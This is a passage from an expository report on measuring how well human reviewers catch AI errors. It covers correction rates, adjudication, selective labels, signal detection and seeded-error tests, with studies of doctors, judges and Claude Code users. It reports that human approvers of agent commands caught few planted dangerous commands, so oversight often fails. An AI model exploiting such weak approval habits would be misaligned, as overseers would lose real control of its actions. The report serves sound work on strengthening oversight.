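| Reviewer error | The reviewer overlooks the receipt on the second page | Change the training, the workload or the screen |
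| Missing information | The reviewer knows from a telephone call that the parcel was lost | Give both the same records |
| Ambiguous rule | The policy allows 30 days but does not say from when | Rewrite the rule |
| Difference of values | Both know the facts, but the reviewer is more generous to a customer who often claims | Decide on a policy |

Reviewers often explain an override by saying they knew something the model did not. This is sometimes true, but an evaluator should check. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested this claim on bail decisions in New York City. They trained a program to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts of each case. If judges departed from their usual pattern because they had noticed something useful in the courtroom, their real decisions should have been better than the predicted ones. Instead,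 releasing defendants in the order the program predicted produced better results. The things that made judges depart from their pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added noise.

### Telling reviewers apart from their cases

If one reviewer corrects 12% of outputs and another corrects 4%, the first may be stricter or may receive harder cases. Correction rates also vary by chance. If every reviewer had an underlying correction rate of 5% and saw 200 cases, individual rates between about 2% and 8% would be unsurprising.

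The cleanest solution is to assign cases at random, so that each reviewer receives a similar mix and differences beyond chance must come from the reviewers. Where random assignment is impractical, shift patterns may come close to it. Kleinberg and colleagues used shift patterns to study judges, because the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. They compared judges within the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, and found that defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency.

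Random assignment can show that reviewers differ, and having two reviewers check the same outputs shows how they differ. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same 200 outputs. One corrects 20 and the other corrects 8, with 6 corrected by both. The cases are identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The more lenient reviewer also corrected two outputs that the stricter one did not, so they differ in which outputs they correct as well as how many. A practical design assigns most cases at random and sends perhaps one in twenty to two reviewers. With enough data, a statistical model can estimate each reviewer's tendency to correct and each case's difficulty together.

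Reviewers can differ in how strict they are or in how they rank the cases. If the New York judges had differed only in strictness, a stricter judge would have jailed everyone a lenient judge jailed, plus the next riskiest defendants. The judges in the second most lenient fifth could have reached their higher jailing rate by jailing the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third of the additional people they jailed came from that group, and the rest had lower predicted risk. Telling strict judges to be more lenient would not have corrected this, because they disagreed with the algorithm about who was risky.

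### Adjudicating disputes

To determine who was right in a disputed case, an evaluator needs further experts or a later outcome. The experts should not know which answer came from the model, because their opinion of AI may bias them for or against it. Evaluators usually label the two answers A and B in random order and put them in the same format, since a model's style can reveal which answer is its own. Ideally, the experts write down their own answer before they see either one. They should also receive some undisputed cases, without being told which, so that they don't assume every case contains a mistake.

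*Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* followed most of this advice in a study of gum disease. Two specialists classified every case independently, without seeing the language model's answers. They differed on 12 cases, settled five by discussion and passed the other seven to a more experienced specialist, who also didn't see the model's answers. The weak point was that, for data-protection reasons, the third specialist saw only the case summaries given to the model, while the first two had full records and X-rays.

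Larger panels can share the work. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening children for rheumatic heart disease, seven experts formed a blinded panel. At least two of them read each heart scan, and a third settled any disagreement. Panel members should vote before they discuss a case, because otherwise they may all adopt the most senior member's opinion. They should also keep a record of the votes, since a 4–3 decision is a weaker standard than a unanimous one.

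In practice, reference standards are often set less rigorously. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets used to evaluate AI systems that read images of the eye. One grader set the standard in 17% of them, two in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The rest did not specify the number. With only one grader, readers cannot tell how much another expert would have disagreed.

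Using later outcomes to judge who was right avoids some of the problems of relying on opinion. A cancer that appears a year after a clear scan is strong evidence that the scan needs another look. But evaluators need to collect outcomes for negative results as well as positive ones. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven linked women with negative screening results to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers that screening detected, so they could not count the ones it missed.

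A single outcome also may not show whether a decision was right. A lender who approves a borrower with an estimated 2% risk of default has not necessarily made a mistake if that borrower defaults. But a 10% default rate across many similar loans would show that the estimate was wrong.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Adjudicating only the disputed cases produces misleading results. Consider 10,000 decisions with two possible answers, in which the reviewer's answer is final. The reviewer and the model disagree on 500, and blind adjudicators find that the model was wrong in 300 of these and the reviewer in 200. If the evaluation stops there, it appears that the model made 300 errors in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer caught them all. The catch rate measured this way is always 100%, because a model error that the reviewer accepts never becomes a dispute.

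The evaluator therefore draws a random sample of 400 from the 9,500 agreed cases and gives it to the same adjudicators. They find that the model and the reviewer were both wrong in eight of them, or 2%. At that rate, about 190 of the 9,500 cases would contain errors that nobody had noticed.

| | Disputed cases only | With the sample of agreed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 300 | 300 + 190 = 490 |
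| Error prevalence | 3% | 4.9% |
| Catch rate | 300 ÷ 300 = 100% | 300 ÷ 490 = 61% |
| Errors left after review | 200 | 200 + 190 = 390 |
| Residual error | 2% | 3.9% |

The estimate of 190 comes from only eight cases, so it is uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 100 to 370 unseen errors, which would put the catch rate between about 75% and 45%. If the evaluator checked 1,600 agreed cases and again found errors in 2%, the interval would narrow to about 135 to 270. The evaluator could also gain precision with fewer checks by sampling more heavily where shared errors are likely or serious, such as cases in which the model had low confidence. The estimate must then weight each sampled case by the number of cases it represents.

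Adjudicating only disputes also inflates the model's measured accuracy when the reviewer's answer is the original standard, because the model gains credit for disputes decided in its favor but loses none for mistakes it shares with the reviewer. In this example, the model agrees with the reviewer 95% of the time before adjudication. Crediting it with the 200 disputes decided in its favor raises its apparent accuracy to 97%, but its actual accuracy is 95.1% once the shared mistakes are counted.

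Medical statisticians have long known about this. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to the practice, which it calls "discrepant resolution", and its problems. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, calls it "discrepancy analysis" and reports that it is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

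Studies of AI still use this practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* evaluated a system in the Welsh health service. Pathologists wrote their reports without AI, so the original comparison was independent. However, the study took a report as correct whenever the AI agreed with it. When they differed, at least two pathologists discussed the case, knowing what the AI had found. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* used CT scans from the same hospital visit to check 11 selected cases in which the AI had flagged a fracture that the radiologist's report did not mention. The study called this check exploratory. It could find fractures that radiologists had left out of their reports, but not those that both the radiologist and the AI had missed.

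The heart-screening study made better use of limited resources by giving a full scan to every child with a positive screening result and to a random sample of those with a negative result. The researchers then used the sample to estimate how many of the remaining children had the disease. Sampling cases where the reviewer and the model agree matters even more when reviewers see the model's answer first, because a reviewer who follows a wrong answer makes an error that checking only disagreements would miss.

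### When the decision hides the outcome

In some fields, the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The known outcomes come only from people a judge considered safe enough to release, so they are not a random sample of all cases.

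In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls the same difficulty as a student consultant to a company that made small loans. Invented figures for 1,000 applications show how this difficulty affects the comparison between a model and loan officers.

| | Officer approves | Officer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Model would approve | 600, outcomes known | 80, outcomes unknown |
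| Model would decline | 100, of whom 25 default and 75 repay | 220, outcomes unknown |

When the model was stricter than the officer, repayment records show that the model was right in 25 cases and the officer in 75. When the model was more lenient, no loan was made, so there is no repayment record. An evaluator can still bound the number of mistakes by considering the two extremes. If all 80 of these rejected applicants would have repaid, the model would have made 75 mistakes on the disputed applications and the officers 105. If all 80 would have defaulted, the model would have made 155 and the officers 25. Either could therefore be more accurate on the disputed applications. The 220 applicants whom both rejected do not affect this comparison, but they may include many reliable borrowers, and asking another expert would not reveal whether they would have repaid.

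Differences in leniency between decision-makers can help when some outcomes are unobserved. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the most lenient judges, because they release the most people and so provide the most observed outcomes. The evaluator uses the model to rank those released defendants by risk and counts the riskiest as detained until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The evaluator then compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear in court with the stricter judge's results. The method requires that the judges see similar defendants, and it provides no evidence about people whom even the lenient judges would detain.

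Kleinberg and colleagues applied similar reasoning to their New York data. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. The paper's better-known estimate, that an algorithm could have cut such failures by about 25% without jailing more people, needs a stronger assumption. The algorithm would release people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to infer how they would have behaved from released defendants with similar records.

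Another solution is to randomise whether the decision-maker sees the model's advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this is enough to calculate the difference in error rates between people with and without advice, even though neither error rate is known. Suppose that each group contains 1,000 defendants. Without advice, judges release 700, of whom 100 fail to appear and 600 appear. With advice, they release 680, of whom 85 fail to appear and 595 appear, so advice prevents 15 wrong releases. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have appeared, but random assignment makes the total number of people who would appear if released about the same in both groups. Releasing five fewer of them therefore means wrongly jailing five more, which leaves a net reduction of ten errors. The calculation assumes that advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would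 not hold if a judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant behaved differently as a result.

Some organisations can create the missing outcomes. A lender can approve a small random share of the applications it would normally decline and treat the losses as the price of the information. A court cannot reasonably release a random share of the defendants it considers dangerous. Where outcomes will stay hidden, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explores using cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. This is a reasonable fallback, but experts can be consistently wrong, and there are no outcomes to check these decisions against.

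### When there is no single right answer

Competent people sometimes still disagree after seeing the same evidence and discussing it. Treating the majority vote as the truth then counts a difference of opinion as an error by the model or the reviewer, and it favours the larger group. In simulations by Omar and colleagues with two groups of raters who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

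People may disagree about the facts or about what the rule requires, and it helps to know which. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against assuming that factual labels can replace judgements about whether someone has broken a rule. A moderator might agree that a post contains an insult and still think that the rule against harassment permits it. An evaluator can ask separately whether the post contains an insult and whether it breaks the rule. If people agree on the insult but not on the violation, further adjudication of individual posts will not resolve the disagreement, and whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide what it means.

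Where several answers are acceptable, the evaluator can count an output as wrong only when nearly all the experts reject it, and report contested outputs separately. For example, suppose five experts judge 100 drafts. If at least four experts reject each of six drafts, and the experts split three to two on another 14, the report should give an error prevalence of 6% with a further 14% contested. Readers may want to decide for themselves whether contested drafts count as errors, and they couldn't do that from a single figure of 6% or 20%.

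If the aim is to represent different groups, Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model against each group separately. They also propose a version of their test that a model fails if it makes the ratings more uniform than people's own. When disagreement reflects real differences between people, closer agreement can mean that the model has dropped a minority's view, even though it would look like an improvement in most reviews.

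## What a correction rate says about the quality of review

A short formula shows how good and bad corrections combine in the correction rate. Let *p* be the error prevalence, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-correction rate. A share *p* of all outputs is wrong, and reviewers correct a share *c* of those, which contributes *p* × *c*. The remaining 1 − *p* are right, and reviewers change a share *f* of those, which contributes (1 − *p*) × *f*. Therefore:

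correction rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

For the shop that reviews refund claims, this gives 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10.5%, the same figure as a direct count. Very different situations can produce the same rate, because an ordinary log contains only the left-hand side of the equation and leaves the three quantities on the right unknown.

| Situation | *p* | *c* | *f* | Correction rate | Errors left |
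|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good model | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Poor reviewer, bad model | 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| Reviewer who only spoils right answers | 0% | none to catch | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and hospitals record high override rates for drug alerts. Both rates are ambiguous in the same way.

The correction rate is more useful once the evaluator has estimated the error prevalence from an adjudicated sample. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, can be no higher than the correction rate divided by the error prevalence. If 20% of outputs are wrong and reviewers change 3%, they catch at most 15% of the errors. A low correction rate can therefore show that reviewers miss most errors. Even a correction rate close to the error prevalence does not show that they catch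 most of them, because some of the changes may spoil right outputs. Suppose that 4% of outputs are wrong and reviewers change 3%. If they never spoil a right output, they catch 75% of the errors. If they spoil 1% of right outputs, they catch 51%, and if they spoil 2%, they catch only 27%. The evaluator therefore has to measure this false-correction rate as well.

When a correction rate falls from 6% to 3%, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) make this point about clinicians who barely edit AI drafts, in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. They also describe a study in which AI models and hospital staff extracted quality measures from records. When the two differed, the AI was right and the person wrong in nearly half of the cases. If those staff had been overwriting the AI's answers,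 nearly half of their corrections would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which is close to the point where review stops being worthwhile.

### When review does more good than harm

For a decision with two possible answers, the same symbols give the residual error:

residual error = *p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Without review, the error rate would be *p*. Subtracting the residual error from *p* leaves *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f*, so review reduces errors only when:

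*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

In other words, more than half of all corrections must be right. The refund staff pass narrowly, with 60 good corrections out of 105.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong, and reviewers correct 100 of them. If they also introduce errors into 100 of the 9,800 correct outputs, or about 1.02%, the review leaves the total number of errors unchanged. If they wrongly change one correct output in fifty, they remove 100 errors and add 196.

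The limit falls as the model improves. Reviewers who catch 50% of errors can spoil up to 12.5% of right outputs without doing net harm when the model is wrong 20% of the time, but only 0.25% when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Installing a better model may therefore turn a useful review into a harmful one, even if the reviewers work as well as before.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the left-hand side is multiplied by ten, and the limit in the 2% example rises from 1.02% to 10.2%. For written text, the evaluator should count a change as a catch only if it makes a wrong output right, and as a false correction only if it makes a right output wrong.

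### Ability and willingness to object

Signal detection theory also provides a way to measure a reviewer's ability separately from their willingness to object. It assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than right ones, but the amounts vary, following two overlapping bell curves with the same spread. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives its unit as the standard deviation. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot distinguish wrong outputs from right ones at all. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for what is here the catch rate.) The formula is:

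d′ = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

The function z, which most spreadsheets include, converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a reviewer catches 61% of errors and changes 2.1% of correct outputs, z(61%) is 0.28 and z(2.1%) is −2.03, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.3.

The theory can also predict what would happen if this reviewer became more or less willing to object, with no change in ability.

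| Threshold for objecting | *f* | *c* | Errors left if the model is wrong 2% of the time | Errors left if it is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5% | 40% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| As measured | 2.1% | 61% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Low | 10% | 85% | 10.1% | 10.5% |

The reviewer's present threshold removes over 40% of the weaker model's errors, but it raises the better model's error rate from 2% to 2.8%. Even the best possible threshold would only lower the better model's rate from 2% to about 1.6%, so a larger improvement would require a reviewer who is better at recognising errors. A manager who responds to one embarrassing miss by telling staff to be more suspicious may push them towards the bottom row, where they catch the most errors but also do the most damage.

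Small samples need a correction, because z is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, a reviewer who catches ten errors out of ten has a catch rate of 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%. Evaluators should also check the assumption of equal spread by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision.

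Reviewers can have a high catch rate but very little ability to tell wrong advice from right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's advice, they rejected the advice, on average, in 80% of cases where it was wrong and 66% of cases where it was right. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4, so most of the high catch rate came from a general reluctance to change their minds.

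The remedy depends on whether the problem is people's ability to tell good advice from bad or their threshold for accepting it. In one dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that simply accepting more advice would have improved people's results considerably. In judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their threshold was already close to neutral, and they needed to become much better at telling good advice from bad.

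An intervention can also shift the threshold and look like an improvement in judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether adding written explanations to AI advice helped people to rely on it appropriately. The share of appropriate decisions rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, explanations affected acceptance about equally whether the advice was right or wrong, and greater acceptance raises the share of appropriate decisions whenever most of the advice is right. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people to recognise wrong advice.

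### Measures that use the reviewer's first answer

When reviewers answer both before and after they see the model's advice, the evaluator can also measure how well they resolve conflicts with it. Schemmer and colleagues defined two ratios for this in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person ended with the right answer.
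- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both ratios are 100% for someone who always resolves a conflict correctly. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first ratio and 0% on relative self-reliance, so an evaluator should report both. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both ratios alongside the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. Like the correction rate, the switch fraction counts good and bad changes together.

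*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate both ratios. In this study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, 22 doctors looked for early cancer in 96 videos, with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. Each doctor judged half of the videos first without the AI and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions, roughly the number that the first order alone would produce (22 × 48 = 1,056).

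| Doctor's decision without and then with AI | AI right (880) | AI wrong (154) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong, became right | 86 | 5 |
| Right, became wrong | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 154 | 79 |

Relative AI reliance is 86 ÷ (86 + 154), or 36%. Relative self-reliance is 50 ÷ (50 + 20), or 71%. The doctors gave up a right answer for wrong advice 20 times, but stayed with a wrong answer despite right advice 154 times, so under-reliance was by far the larger problem. The four experts accepted right advice less often than the 18 other doctors (28% compared with 38%) and resisted wrong advice about equally well, though four people are too few to generalize from. In later interviews, doctors often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

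Counting only changed decisions would have made the review look much better. The doctors changed 122 decisions, and 91 of those changes (75%) were for the better. That figure excludes the 154 missed opportunities because the doctors left those decisions unchanged. Even the study's abstract uses the wrong denominator when it gives the share of initially correct diagnoses that became incorrect as 9%. That percentage is 11 of the 122 changes. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 (4%) became incorrect.

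The break-even condition also applies here if we treat the doctors' final decisions as a review of the AI's. The doctors ended with the right answer in 55 of the 154 cases the AI got wrong, and with the wrong answer in 165 of the 880 it got right. Bad corrections outnumbered good ones by three to one, so the final error rate was 25.5%, compared with 14.9% for the AI alone. The AI still helped the doctors, who were wrong 31.3% of the time without it.

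Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in the AI would have led to about 16% more correct assessments. That figure counts the 165 correct AI answers the doctors rejected but leaves out the 55 wrong ones they corrected. The net gain would have been 110 cases, or 10.6 percentage points. Just over half of the videos showed cancer or its precursors, a far higher share than a doctor would see in routine checks, so neither figure predicts what would happen in a clinic.

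### Mistakes that people would have made anyway

When the AI was wrong in the Barrett's study, the doctors ended with the same wrong answer in 99 cases. In 79 of these, they had given that answer without the AI, so only the other 20 show over-reliance in the narrow sense.

A randomised simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), reached a similar result with a different method. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 difficult cases, while an AI assistant listened. The assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but a computer decided at random whether the doctor saw them. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without having seen its suggestions.

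| | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 140 | 120 |
| Assistant's leading suggestion was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |

Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong advice made the same mistake more than half of the time. Doctors who weren't shown the advice made it in 40.4% of cases anyway, so the display could account for only about 16 percentage points. Without this comparison, every shared mistake could have been taken for a doctor following the advice. Difficult cases may mislead doctors and models in the same way. The assistant also worked from the doctor's conversation with the patient, so a doctor who pursued the wrong idea may have led it to the same wrong diagnosis.

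Even that 16-point difference is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the researchers estimated a difference of 17.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which is not statistically significant. The interval includes both no effect and a large one, so the result does not show that the display was harmless. A study would need roughly 140 wrong suggestions in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and this one had about 50.

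The assistant also helped the doctors. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with suggestions and 65% without. The doctors had no access to reference works or colleagues, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would in a surgery. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

To attribute mistakes to a model's advice, an evaluator therefore needs a baseline for how people decide without it. Asking reviewers for their own answer first provides one for every case, but it takes extra time, and people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. Hiding the output from a random group avoids that effect, but it gives only a comparison of averages and needs many cases in which the model is wrong. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, collecting 140 such cases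 in each of the two groups would take about 14,000 reviews in total.

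## Testing reviewers with known errors

A seeded error is an output that the evaluator knows to be wrong and places among ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer corrects it. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate on those errors is 60%. Without seeding, collecting enough mistakes from a good model can take thousands of reviews because they are so rare, and experts then have to establish which outputs were wrong.

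Airport security has used this method, called "threat image projection", for more than twenty years. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener flags the bag or lets it through, then sees a message that the threat was artificial. The airport learns how often its staff catch threats that rarely appear in real luggage, and the screeners get practice at recognising them.

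Seeding AI outputs with errors is usually harder than seeding bags with weapons. A gun is out of place in any cabin bag, but a 50 mg dose is wrong only for some patients, so whoever writes the errors has to know the cases.

### Designing the test

The seeds should resemble errors that the model makes. The best source is a collection of errors that adjudicators found in earlier outputs, with the names and dates changed. Otherwise, the evaluator can alter a correct output in a way that is typical of the model. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked three educators and two other specialists to help construct plausible mistakes in the marking of school exercises, then had ChatGPT-4o mark exercises to check that it made similar mistakes.

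Seeded letters should differ from real ones only in the error. If they lack a reference number, for example, reviewers will soon learn to spot the test. Some seeds should leave out something important, such as an allergy, because people easily miss what an automated aid fails to mention. Even careful seeds probably make reviewers look too good, because evaluators can only model them on errors that somebody has noticed.

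Seeded errors should also vary in severity, and the results should show each level separately. The table gives invented results for a clinic whose doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients.

| Severity | Example | Seeds corrected | Share of the model's real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong opening hours | 9 of 20 (45%) | 70% |
| Moderate | No mention of a follow-up test | 12 of 20 (60%) | 25% |
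| Severe | Ten times the right dose | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5% |

The doctors corrected 39 of the 60 seeded errors, or 65%. The clinic seeded equal numbers of each kind, but most of the model's real errors are minor. Weighting the three catch rates by the last column gives an expected catch rate of about 51% in ordinary work. The clinic may reasonably care more about the 90% catch rate for severe errors, although with only 20 of those seeded, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

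The evaluator mixes the seeded errors into the normal queue at unpredictable times, along with some outputs that experts have confirmed are correct. Without these correct outputs, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The evaluator also uses them to measure the false-correction rate, which is needed to calculate d′.

Staff can know that the organisation runs such tests, but they shouldn't know when. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of the participants told about possible AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. These figures are self-reports, not counts of errors caught, but they suggest that announcing when a test will happen could change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

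Before the test starts, the evaluator must also decide what counts as catching an error. A reviewer may notice that a diagnosis is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, scored an answer as automation bias when it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This rule separates matching answers from other mistakes, but it also counts wrong answers that trainees would have given without the AI.

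A missed seed must not hurt anyone, so the software should recognise each seed by a hidden identifier and stop it from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides. It should also prevent indirect harm, such as a doctor phoning a real patient about an invented test result, which is why fictitious patients or closed cases are safer. When a person supervises a system while it acts, as with a car or an agent that controls equipment, the test should usually run in a simulator.

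Afterwards, the evaluator tells reviewers which outputs were seeded with errors and what the errors were. Otherwise, a reviewer who accepted a false statement about a drug may go on believing it. Airport screeners are told about each seed immediately, so they can learn from it. In a short experiment, it is better to wait until the end, because revealing the first seed would make reviewers more alert to later ones.

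### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People who search for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have shown it in laboratory experiments, including searches for weapons in images of bags. Someone who has checked hundreds of bags without finding a weapon tends to stop searching the next one sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

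A reviewer can show this effect without any lapse of attention. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2.3, as in the earlier example, who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. She should object only when an output is more likely to be wrong than right. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm, signal detection theory puts her best threshold at:

threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) ÷ d′

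A reviewer flags an output when her suspicion passes a threshold, measured in standard deviations above her average suspicion of correct outputs. As errors become rarer, the threshold rises and she catches a smaller share of them.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False-correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 58% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 71% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 87% | 12.5% |

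Her ability is the same in every row. She would catch 87% of the errors in a test set where half of the outputs were wrong, but only 29% in ordinary work with a model that is wrong 2% of the time. Real reviewers don't adjust to the error rate this precisely, but a test with too many seeded errors will overstate their catch rate for the same reason.

Experiments on medical images often include a far higher share of disease cases than a clinic would see. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer to examine how high prevalence affects radiologists. By contrast, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a large Swedish screening trial in which standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women.

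A workplace test can stay much closer to ordinary conditions. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 outputs a month and 200 of them are wrong. Adding 50 seeded errors raises the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 2.5%, while adding 2,000 would raise it to 18%. At 50 a month, the team would see 600 seeded errors in a year, enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 4 percentage points. A reviewer who handles a twentieth of the work would see only 30 of them, which would widen the margin to about 18 points. The test can therefore measure how well the team catches errors long before it can rank individual reviewers.

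An organisation may also seed heavily on purpose and keep doing so permanently, as airports do. Reviewers then see more errors in their normal work, so they should catch more of the real ones too. The measured catch rate applies to those conditions and may fall if the seeding ends. Reviewers will also reject more correct outputs. Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures applies here too, since people who see many planted errors may stop trusting the system.

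### One dangerous command per tester

In a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic gave each participant only one seeded error. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

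Only 143 of the 1,053 testers rejected the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a 95% interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the commands (89%), so it was possible to recognise them. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

The decline fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, but part of it may have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If it did not, the late commands may have gone disproportionately to people who approved requests quickly and so got through more of them. Anthropic also does not say how many testers were in the late group. If there were 100, the confidence interval around 5% would run from about 2% to 11%, which is still below the early rate.

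Real users approve 97% of permission requests, but the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so users could easily approve that many requests while hardly reading them. Users are willing to say no to the agent, since they reject 39% of its plans. However, Anthropic did not seed errors into plans, so the 39% does not show that users would catch a dangerous one.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to other settings. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify making automatic approval the default. The testers worked in an artificial workspace with none of their own files to lose, which could have made them less careful than real users, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful.

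The study also reports no false-correction rate for the testers, so we can't calculate how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. Their d′ would be about 0.8 if they rejected 3% of ordinary requests, as real users did, about 1.5 if they rejected 0.5%, and zero if they rejected 13.6%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we also can't tell whether one tester in seven was consistently careful or every tester would catch about one dangerous command in seven.

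### Wrong suggestions and experienced reviewers

Wrong suggestions also affect radiologists, who have the expertise and professional habit of examining scans closely, whereas someone clicking through requests in an unfamiliar workspace might not care. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

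AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Experience of the radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

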